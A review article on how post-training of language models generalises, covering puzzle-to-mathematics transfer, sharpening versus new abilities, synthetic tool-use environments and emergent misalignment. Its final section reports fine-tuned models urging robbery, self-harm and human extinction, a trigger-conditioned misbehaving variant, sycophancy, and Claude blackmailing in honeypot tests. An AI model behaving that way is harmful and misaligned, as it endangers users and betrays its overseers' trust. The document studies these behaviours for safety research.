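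The novelty bonus is meant to preserve these alternatives. For each correct solution, the researchers find the 100 tokens that the model from the imitation stage considers least likely, and average their surprise (−log probability). They measure how many standard deviations this average is above or below the mean for the other correct solutions to the same problem, limit the result to between −2 and 2, and add a tenth of it to the reward. A correct solution 1.5 standard deviations more surprising than average gets an extra 0.15. Wrong solutions get no bonus.

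Olmo 3's mathematical knowledge came from pretraining and instruction tuning, which included plenty of mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues say that training on puzzles improved how the model searches and checks but added no mathematical content. Some of the new habits came from the teacher, a general-purpose DeepSeek model that can also do mathematics. The teacher's way of working through a puzzle may resemble its way of working through a proof.

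Most of the improvement on AIME came from imitation. The average score on the four kinds of puzzle rose by about 32 points after imitation and by another 31 after standard reinforcement learning. AIME pass@1 rose by 17.6 and 2.6 points in the same two stages, which gives transfer ratios of about 0.54 and 0.08. This comparison may favour imitation, which came first and may have made the gains that were easiest to get. Still, the result shows that learning from examples can transfer widely when the examples demonstrate a way of working.

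The extra 7 points from the novelty bonus are uncertain. The novelty model solved 16 problems that the standard model didn't, and the standard model solved 9 that the novelty model didn't. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time. The researchers also reported the novelty model's results from the training step where it did best on mathematics, which favours it. The rise from 16% to 36% over the whole process is too large to be chance.

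The link between the bonus and backtracking is weaker still. On those 16 problems, the novelty model produced 24 correct solutions in 512 attempts, and only 3 of them contained the pattern the researchers were looking for, in which the model proposes a hypothesis and then backtracks. The pattern was more common in correct solutions than in failed ones, where it appeared in 8 of 488, but it can't explain the other 21 successes. With so few correct solutions per problem, the standard model may have failed some of the 16 by chance. A model with a 1 in 32 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 32 attempts about 36% of the time.

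### The claim that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that standard reinforcement learning gives a model no new abilities. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem in some tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

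An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and B in 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving B, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 61%.

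Yue and colleagues also found that a base model could solve nearly all the AIME24 problems that its trained version could. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for most of these problems. In a test of only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical ones.

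By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. This makes sense, because a teacher model can provide solutions that the student would never have produced. The word "generalise" needs care here, since the student may be using the teacher's methods on problems where the teacher would have used them too.

Some of the replies dispute how general the result is. Cheng and colleagues reproduced it for their 7-billion-parameter model on AIME24, where the base model caught up at 64 attempts. Their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model throughout the range they tested. Both trained models also solved more logic-grid puzzles than their base models at large k, although they had trained on such puzzles. Raising the randomness of sampling recovered some of the lost coverage, so pass@k partly depends on settings. (Yue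 and colleagues tried this as well, and found that it closed only part of the gap.)

The puzzle-to-mathematics study is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues' findings than it seems. Maniparambil and colleagues contrast their pass@32 gains with those findings, but a base model that catches up at 64 attempts may still be well behind at 32. They also started standard reinforcement learning from a model already trained to imitate a teacher.

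Cai and colleagues accept the diagnosis and propose a remedy. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points. They then tried a different procedure in three rounds. In each round, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, had a teacher write solutions to about 20 of them, fine-tuned the model on these solutions and continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. A few examples can therefore help a model learn from problems that produced no reward before, but this fits Yue and colleagues' view that new solution methods have to come from outside reinforcement learning.

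Zhang and colleagues studied what the training changes within an answer. Their base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per attempt, and the trained version solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain alone.

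The base model could write nearly everything itself, which fits well with the sharpening view, but training also changed some decisions, rather than only making the model more confident in the ones it already preferred. At the points where the models disagreed, using the base model's own first choice recovered much less than using the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple sharpening by sampling the base model's answers according to the fourth power of their probability, which makes likely answers much likelier. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. An early decision can redirect the rest of an answer, and answers with the substitutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

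For the small and medium-sized models in these studies, "mostly sharpening" seems a fair description of standard reinforcement learning in mathematics, but "only sharpening" is too strong. The distinction matters less in practice than the dispute suggests. A user who gets one answer and can't check it has no use for a solution that appears once in 256 attempts, so raising its probability to one in two is, for that user, a new ability. None of these experiments tested the much longer training used for leading models.

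### Combining skills the model already has

A model could also learn something new by combining old skills in a new way. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero.

Other studies had more success, probably because their training included combinations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and remained unreliable on ones nested to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).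 *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests why the results differ. Its models had to solve chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if it had covered only the individual steps. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier one in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills. A plausible explanation is that a model has to complete a chain at least occasionally to get a reward that training can amplify.

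This favours building targeted data from whole tasks rather than isolated drills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In the accounting example, exercises that run from the invoices to the final tax return should be more useful than separate exercises on each step, provided the model sometimes gets to the end.

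### Training on the test itself

Most reported gains come from tests whose problems the model hasn't seen. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much this precaution matters. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another directly on its test set, then gave both the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test,

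where P_test is the score of the copy trained on the test set and P_train that of the copy trained on the training set. With reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 87.98% and 87.04% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, a gap of 1.1%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap was never larger than this.

With imitation, the gap was between 5% and 36%, but this is not a fair test of whether reinforcement learning generalises and imitation memorises, because the imitation models were poor. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% on MATH before any training, 42.0% after imitating worked solutions from the training set and 64.2% after imitating the test set. Imitation therefore made the model worse even on problems it had practised, whereas the puzzle solutions from DeepSeek's model had the opposite effect.

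The gap is small for reinforcement learning because the model learns only whether its answer was right, which reveals much less about the test than reading the solutions would. Most of the gain also comes from very little data. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 52.2% to 72.9% after training on a tenth of the training set. Training on the whole set took it to 75.2%, and training on the test set itself took it to 75.6%. The model probably learned little medicine from so few questions, and mostly learned how to approach this kind of question or how to present the answer.

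A gain on unseen problems from the same benchmark therefore shows that the model didn't just memorise answers, but the gain can still come from shallow generalisation, as may have happened with Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries.

Chen and colleagues also tested models on problems with changed rules, such as adding and subtracting before multiplying. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the changed ones, and in one example the model ignored the new rule and used the normal order. They call this recitation, but they report no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so it may already have had this habit.

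Their most useful test measured how performance changed as test problems became less similar to the training problems. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and sorted other problems into five groups by how similar their embeddings were to the training set. From the nearest group to the farthest, the 7-billion-parameter model's score changed by 7.25, 6.5, 5.0, 1.25 and −2.5 points. Each group had only 80 problems, so the drop in the farthest group amounts to two problems and may be due to chance. The steady decline across groups is more convincing, especially as it also appeared in the 3-billion-parameter model, which went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75.

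## Many synthetic environments for tool-using agents

Reinforcement learning on 2,000 closely related problems helped less as the test problems became less similar to the training problems. A developer could respond by making the training data much broader, in the hope that many narrow gains add up to a general one. Much of the research on this idea concerns agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar or a shop's ordering system. Language models can now write both the tools and the tasks, so broad training data has become fairly easy to produce.

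### What an environment contains

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 64 imitation apps in eight categories, including shopping, music and finance. Each app has a database and tools, Python functions that read or change the database. The median app has 144 tools. Each task adds an instruction, a starting state for the database, and a short program, called a checker, that inspects the database after the attempt.

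If the instruction is to buy a red mug, the database must contain a red mug and the user's account. The researchers also add distractors, such as similar products and old orders. To make sure each task works, the language model writes a reference solution. The researchers keep a task only if the checker rejects the starting state and accepts the state after the reference solution has run. The agent sees only the instruction, so it has to look up which apps and tools exist, read their documentation and write code that calls them.

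A training set has A apps, T instructions per app, S starting databases per instruction and D batches of data in each database. One batch holds the data the task needs, and any others are distractors. The number of tasks is N = A × T × S, so an instruction with four databases counts as four tasks.

The researchers generated 458,752 tasks and collected one successful solution to each from the model GLM-5.2. They then trained 849 models on different selections of these tasks, starting from Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All of them learned by imitating GLM-5.2's solutions, because reinforcement learning on every selection would have cost too much.

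### How to spend a fixed number of tasks

Szot and colleagues tested each model on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in apps, and on four new apps from their own generator. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the model's score before training and 1 is the best score that any trained model reached. The law they fitted is

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν,

where P is the predicted score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The factor with A, S and D is a ceiling, which rises with the variety of apps and data. The factor with T is the share of that ceiling the model reaches, which rises with the number of instructions per app. The other five symbols are constants, fitted separately for each model size. For the 9-billion-parameter model, c₀ is −0.25, c_A is 0.236, b₀ is −0.41, b_T is 0.495 and ν is 1.46.

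The table applies the law for this model to two budgets.

| Tasks | Apps (A) | Instructions per app (T) | Databases (S) | Data batches (D) | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 128 | 4 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
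| 32,768 | 64 | 128 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

With 512 tasks, concentrating on a few apps works better, because the model learns too little from eight instructions per app. With 32,768 tasks, a model trained on 1,024 instructions per app has almost reached its ceiling, so only more variety can help much.

The direct comparisons show the same switch. Eight apps worked best for 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps worked best from 4,096 tasks upwards. One database per instruction worked best for small budgets, and four worked best above 4,096 tasks. New apps helped even though the old ones still had unused tools. With 1,024 instructions per app, the tasks used only about half of a typical app's tools.

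The researchers trained models on the two 32,768-task mixtures in the third and last rows. At 9 billion parameters, the broader mixture raised the score on AppWorld's harder tasks from 53.0% to 56.2%, and on the new apps from 56.0% to 63.0%. At 27 billion, the AppWorld scores were almost the same (73.8% and 74.1%). The broader mixture also had more distractors, which, according to the law, account for over a quarter of its predicted advantage.

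To test the law, Szot and colleagues fitted it to the three quarters of runs that used the least computation, then predicted the results of the remaining runs. Some of the remaining runs used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. The composition of the data matters, at least for these tests.

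A, S and D appear in the law only as a product, so doubling the number of apps has the same predicted effect as doubling the distractors. The law therefore can't show whether models learn something from new tools that they don't learn from harder databases. The fitted exponent ν also ranges from 0.05 to 20 across the four model sizes, which suggests that the formula summarises the results rather than describing a mechanism.

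### Diversity against quantity in other studies

Other datasets show a similar pattern. When Szot and colleagues used tasks from a different generator, training on 32 apps worked better than training on 16 with 1,024 tasks, but generally not with fewer tasks. When they trained models on Nemotron-Agentic, a collection of 335,000 simpler, simulated tool interactions, scores fell in five of eight comparisons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DIVE* that more diverse tools and tasks improved performance on unfamiliar tests more than extra data did, even with a quarter as many examples. Training on web research with a fixed pair of search and browsing tools transferred weakly and sometimes hurt performance.

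Several studies have simply added environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four kinds of tool-use task rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 804 environments from records of tool use and raised a model's average on seven tool-use tests from 23.0 to 41.0. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns between 50 and 85 environments, but its last step added only 10, compared with 25 in the step before.

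Diminishing returns don't show whether the models are learning a general skill or filling gaps in their coverage. Either could produce them, because a model needs fewer new examples once it has the skill, and has fewer gaps left to fill as its coverage grows.

### How far the Apple tests were from the training

The new apps from Apple's generator are the test most similar to the training data, so they can be the target for a transfer ratio. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model before training and after four passes through the full dataset.

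| Test | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps from the same generator | 1.5% | 64.0% | +62.5 | – |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 26.4% | 77.0% | +50.6 | 0.81 |
| BFCL, tool use over several turns | 39.3% | 53.6% | +14.3 | 0.23 |
| ASTRA-Bench, a personal assistant | 71.8% | 76.8% | +5.0 | 0.08 |

All four tests measure tool use. The new apps covered shopping, messaging, finance and music, as did the training apps. AppWorld also consists of everyday apps, and the researchers based their action format on it. The low ratio for ASTRA-Bench is partly a ceiling effect, since even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 0.45.

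Some of the gains may come from practice with the format. Every test used the same interface and prompt as the training. Agents could write at most 4,096 tokens per step, including their reasoning, so the untrained model may sometimes have reached the limit before it acted. This would help explain why a model that solved 72% of ASTRA-Bench solved almost none of the tasks in the new apps.

But format can't easily explain why a broader mixture did better than a narrower one with the same interface and number of tasks. Each training task also used only one app, whereas AppWorld tasks often combine several, so the models did more than repeat sequences of actions they had practised.

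### Tasks built from written instructions

In *Skill2Env*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced 2,963 tasks from more than 3,000 "skills", which are public folders of instructions and scripts that explain a type of job to an agent. They added difficulties, such as conflicting records, and made a task harder when a model did well on it. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 1,500 high-scoring solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

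The average score on seven agent tests rose from 36.6 to 45.0. The gains were largest on the two tests most like the training. Scores rose 14.3 points on SkillsBench, where agents use skills, and 13.5 on Terminal-Bench, where they work from a command line. The model gained 7.7 points on fixing software in several programming languages, and 4.5 to 7.3 points on the four tests of business, service and assistant tasks. With SkillsBench as the target, the transfer ratios range from 0.31 to 0.94.

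The Terminal-Bench result is unlikely to depend on a single harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The researchers repeated the test with four harnesses, and the gains were between 11 and 17 points.

Training on only 500 solutions to the hardened tasks produced about three-quarters of the full gain, with an average score of 42.9. With 500 solutions to the original versions, the model averaged 40.6. Such a small dataset can't cover much of what the seven tests require, so the model probably learned a way of working from its teacher, or made better use of skills it already had.

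### New combinations and longer workflows

In *CrossEnv* (2026), Yu, Lan and colleagues built tasks that need several services at once. For example, an agent might have to book a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 800 solutions to single-environment tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 2,154 tasks that each needed at least two environments.

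One test paired environments that the models had seen in training, but never together. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 24 percentage points on these new pairs and by 30 on pairs it had seen. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 16 points on new pairs and 28 on familiar ones. With 150 tasks in each group, even this 12-point difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain seems to carry over to new combinations of familiar environments.

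Another test used longer workflows, with reference solutions of 16 to 18 or 24 to 28 tool calls, compared with at most 14 in training. Successive stages of training raised the share of checks that the two larger models passed, though the smallest model got worse late in training on the longer tasks. This measure gives credit for partial progress, so it doesn't show that the models could finish such tasks reliably.

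On outside tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.4% to 23.6% on Claw-Eval, a set of general assistant tasks, and from 1.7% to 10.8% on a test of planning purchases. On τ²-bench, where an agent serves customers under a company's rules, it rose only from 11.5% to 12.3%, or three more tasks out of 375. Yu and colleagues also found average gains on the quarter of each test's instructions least similar to the training instructions. However, they measured similarity by wording, and two tasks worded differently may still need the same actions.

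They also compared reinforcement learning on single environments with reinforcement learning on several, starting from the same fine-tuned model. Training on single environments gave a Claw-Eval score of 15.4%, and training on several gave 20.0%. On the planning test, the scores were 6.7% and 7.5%, a difference of one task. This modestly supports the earlier finding that practising whole tasks is more useful than practising isolated steps.

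### From rebuilding programs to repairing them

In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one demanding kind of task. The agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The researchers built 562 such environments and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on 973 of GLM-5.2's attempts, which averaged about 180 turns.

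ProgramBench has the same kind of task with different programs, so it is the target here. The other seven tests all involve software, but most require changes to existing code.

| Test | Task | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program | 38.0% | 49.5% | +11.5 | – |
| RepoZero-C2Rust | Translate a project from C to Rust | 47.0% | 78.0% | +31.0 | 2.7 |
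| NL2Repo, with tests | Write a project from a description | 61.3% | 72.0% | +10.7 | 0.93 |
| NL2Repo, without tests | Write a project from a description | 18.9% | 23.5% | +4.6 | 0.40 |
| DeepSWE | Long changes to existing code | 1.8% | 15.9% | +14.2 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix existing code | 68.8% | 73.8% | +5.0 | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix existing code | 45.4% | 51.3% | +5.9 | 0.51 |
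| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix existing code | 62.6% | 67.8% | +5.2 | 0.45 |
| FeatBench | Add a feature | 50.1% | 55.1% | +4.9 | 0.43 |

The ratios are rough because the tests score success differently: ProgramBench gives partial credit, while SWE-bench counts only fully resolved problems. Still, a model trained to write programs from scratch also got better at repairing other people's, which is real transfer within software engineering. Copied solutions are an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues found that five of the seven tests shared no code repositories with the training data. The other two shared only two or three each, and the tasks were different.

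Part of the gain may come from persistence. On ProgramBench, the trained model used 5.7 times as many tokens as the original and made more than twice as many tool calls. A smaller share of its commands failed and it explored more of the reference program, so it was not merely producing more text. But a model that works for longer will do better on many long tasks even if its knowledge of programming has not improved. A useful control would be to make the original model work for just as long.

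### General skill or denser coverage

These results suggest that broad training teaches habits that work across many tools, such as reading the documentation, carrying a result from one step to the next and checking a record after changing it. Each habit could be a simple heuristic, but a large set of them would be a general skill within tool use and would explain why models can handle new apps and new combinations.

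There is much less evidence that the skills gained extend beyond tool use and software. The gains in these studies were often largest on tests that resembled the training, and the outside tests were all for agents. The results are therefore at least as consistent with denser coverage of one broad domain as with a general improvement in reasoning.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that agents need environments with different rules, not only more tasks under the same rules. They propose measuring the distance between two environments by running the same agents in both and comparing what happens. If no agent's experience differs, the distance is zero. One weakness of this measure is that renaming every tool makes two environments look different, although an agent that reads the documentation would cope easily. Their suggestion to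 change one part of an environment at a time is more useful for designing a test.

Such a test could train one model on 8 apps and another on 64, with the same number of tasks and the same interface. Both would then face a series of increasingly unfamiliar problems:

- new apps in a familiar category
- apps from a category that the training left out, such as finance
- a familiar app with an invented rule, such as payments that take effect only after a second confirmation on the following day
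- an interface with a screen and mouse instead of Python
- problems without tools, such as finding the flaw in a legal argument

If breadth builds a general skill, the 64-app model should keep its lead even on tasks unlike anything either model has trained on. If breadth mainly provides denser coverage, the lead should shrink towards zero as tasks become less similar to the nearest training example. The invented rule would be especially informative, because pretraining has probably covered ordinary payments but not this rule. A third model, trained on trivial tasks in the same interface, would show how much of any gain comes from learning the format. Apple's researchers could run the finance test with their existing data by training on seven of their eight categories and testing on the eighth.

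## Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

A model's conduct can change far outside the subject of its training, even though broader training helped agents mainly on tasks that resembled it. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

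### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and co-workers also ran controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, and the intention that the answers imply seems to matter more. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) mentions a further version in which the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. That model misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present.

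*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each subject, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training a model on wrong answers in any one subject made it misbehave broadly, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was just as clear in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

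Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers that people had written on a public chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Some of the measured change may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from anything bad in the data.

### Side effects of harmless facts

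Later in 2025, Betley and co-workers reported "weird generalisation", in which harmless training data changes a model's conduct unexpectedly. In the best-known example, a model trained on old names for birds answers as if it were the 19th century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduces another example with Qwen3-14B. The model was trained only to match numbers with cities, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. Afterwards it brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted, although the training data contained no nationalist text.

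*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests for the 19th-century persona with 81 questions. Some are direct, such as "What year is it right now?", while others have no obvious link to history, such as where someone should go if they fall seriously ill. If a model gives Victorian answers to the indirect questions, training has changed more than the date it gives.

### How much the measurement matters

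Most studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions, and the choice of questions strongly affects the result. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out items on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

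Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% uses up half of the possible increase, so Δ is 0.5.

Fine-tuning on bad financial advice led to misaligned answers to the usual eight questions 18% of the time, averaged over the eight models. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, scored 0% on those questions but did become more discriminatory (Δ = 0.18). Even when two fine-tuned models had identical scores on the eight questions, they usually differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

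The average Δ also differed widely between models. It was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, because it also did 6.7 points worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Qwen3.8's unusual architecture may have protected it, because the fine-tuning method changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

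The form of the training data also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets to present the same content as either a request for advice or a programming task. The less effective format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), a model trained on bad financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, and then resisted further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

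Some of the reported misalignment may not be emergent. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found that several benign datasets also made Qwen3-4B look misaligned by the usual method. After reading the answers, they concluded that the method counts several types of response that it shouldn't. In Domingues and colleagues' study, by contrast, models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. The effect therefore seems real, but a single rate from eight questions is a poor measure of its size.

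### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

A dataset of bad medical advice fits at least two rules: "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice". Nothing in the data favours the first, and the second is simpler because the model doesn't have to check the subject. Pretraining has also exposed the model to many careless and malicious characters. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a broad disposition the model already has, because this takes a smaller change than learning a new, narrow rule. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

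This would explain the controls. A helpful teacher might write insecure code for a class, so the educational examples don't require a malicious character. The data with the trigger includes both good and bad conduct, so "always behave badly" no longer fits it.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably didn't have to learn malicious conduct entirely from the training.

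A prompt can produce a similar change without any training. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change was abrupt, as one would expect if each fact multiplied the odds that the model takes on the character. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each fact multiplies them by 4. After five facts they are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

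Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No run fitted the data equally well while behaving noticeably better elsewhere. But Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, were able to reduce the spread by changing which layers they trained. They measured the share of unsafe answers inside and outside the training subject and found that, to a good approximation,

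Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β works like a transfer ratio on this scale. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so settings that reduced the spread also reduced learning of the target behaviour.

Training only three layers changed the slope, β. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If the share of unsafe medical answers rises from 50% to 84%, a share of unsafe home-repair answers that starts at 16% rises to 36% with the first slope but only 26% with the second. A narrower solution therefore exists, though ordinary training doesn't tend to produce it. This fits the leading account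 quite well.

After training on sycophantic legal advice, models were about as sycophantic on finance, security and sports as on law, whichever layers the researchers trained. These were all requests for advice, however, so flattering the user on a new subject may require little generalisation.

### Evidence against a single evil persona

Li and colleagues found that the subject of a question affects how harmfully a fine-tuned model answers it, which shouldn't matter much if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, and measured how far the original model's internal activity on each one was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model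 and dataset. The correlation looks somewhat stronger because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best fit, but it was only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

Different datasets also seem to work through different mechanisms. Earlier studies found a shared "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates bad answers from good ones. Li and colleagues compared these directions in Olmo models and found that the medical-advice and financial-advice models had similar ones (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical-advice and insecure-code models did not (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%, which is hard to explain if both models share one evil persona.

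Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting the model to be evil. With the prompt, harmfulness was on average almost unrelated to distance from the training data, but the relationship varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with directions.

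Hunter and colleagues tested the idea that training selects a character. They worked with 24 traits, including honesty-related and power-seeking ones, strengthening one at a time and measuring the effect on the others. These side effects were fairly similar when they fine-tuned different models on the same trait (a correlation of 0.71), but less similar when they compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (0.42). If training only selected a character, the training method should matter less.

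The median change in the other traits was about 0.27 of the change in the target. This is larger than a comparable transfer ratio would be, because it counts changes in both directions. It also includes drift, which occurs whichever trait the researchers target. The side effects were also hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions correlated at most 0.35 with the actual changes after fine-tuning.

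The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the leading account. Fine-tuning often strengthens dispositions the model already has, but which ones it strengthens depends on the fine-tuning data, and the effect weakens in situations less like that data.

### Synthetic data for good conduct

Narrow training might spread good conduct as well as bad. Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026. One approach trained Claude on honeypots, which are invented situations that resemble the tests and give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Another trained it on conversations in which a user faces a difficult ethical choice and Claude gives advice. These conversations look quite unlike the tests, in which Claude itself might, for example, blackmail someone.

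The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that training on 3 million tokens of advice improved the test score as much as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypots, and led to better results on a separate assessment of conduct. This is good evidence of transfer, because memorised responses to honeypots can't explain it. According to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after honeypot training, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them is less informative than comparing the datasets.

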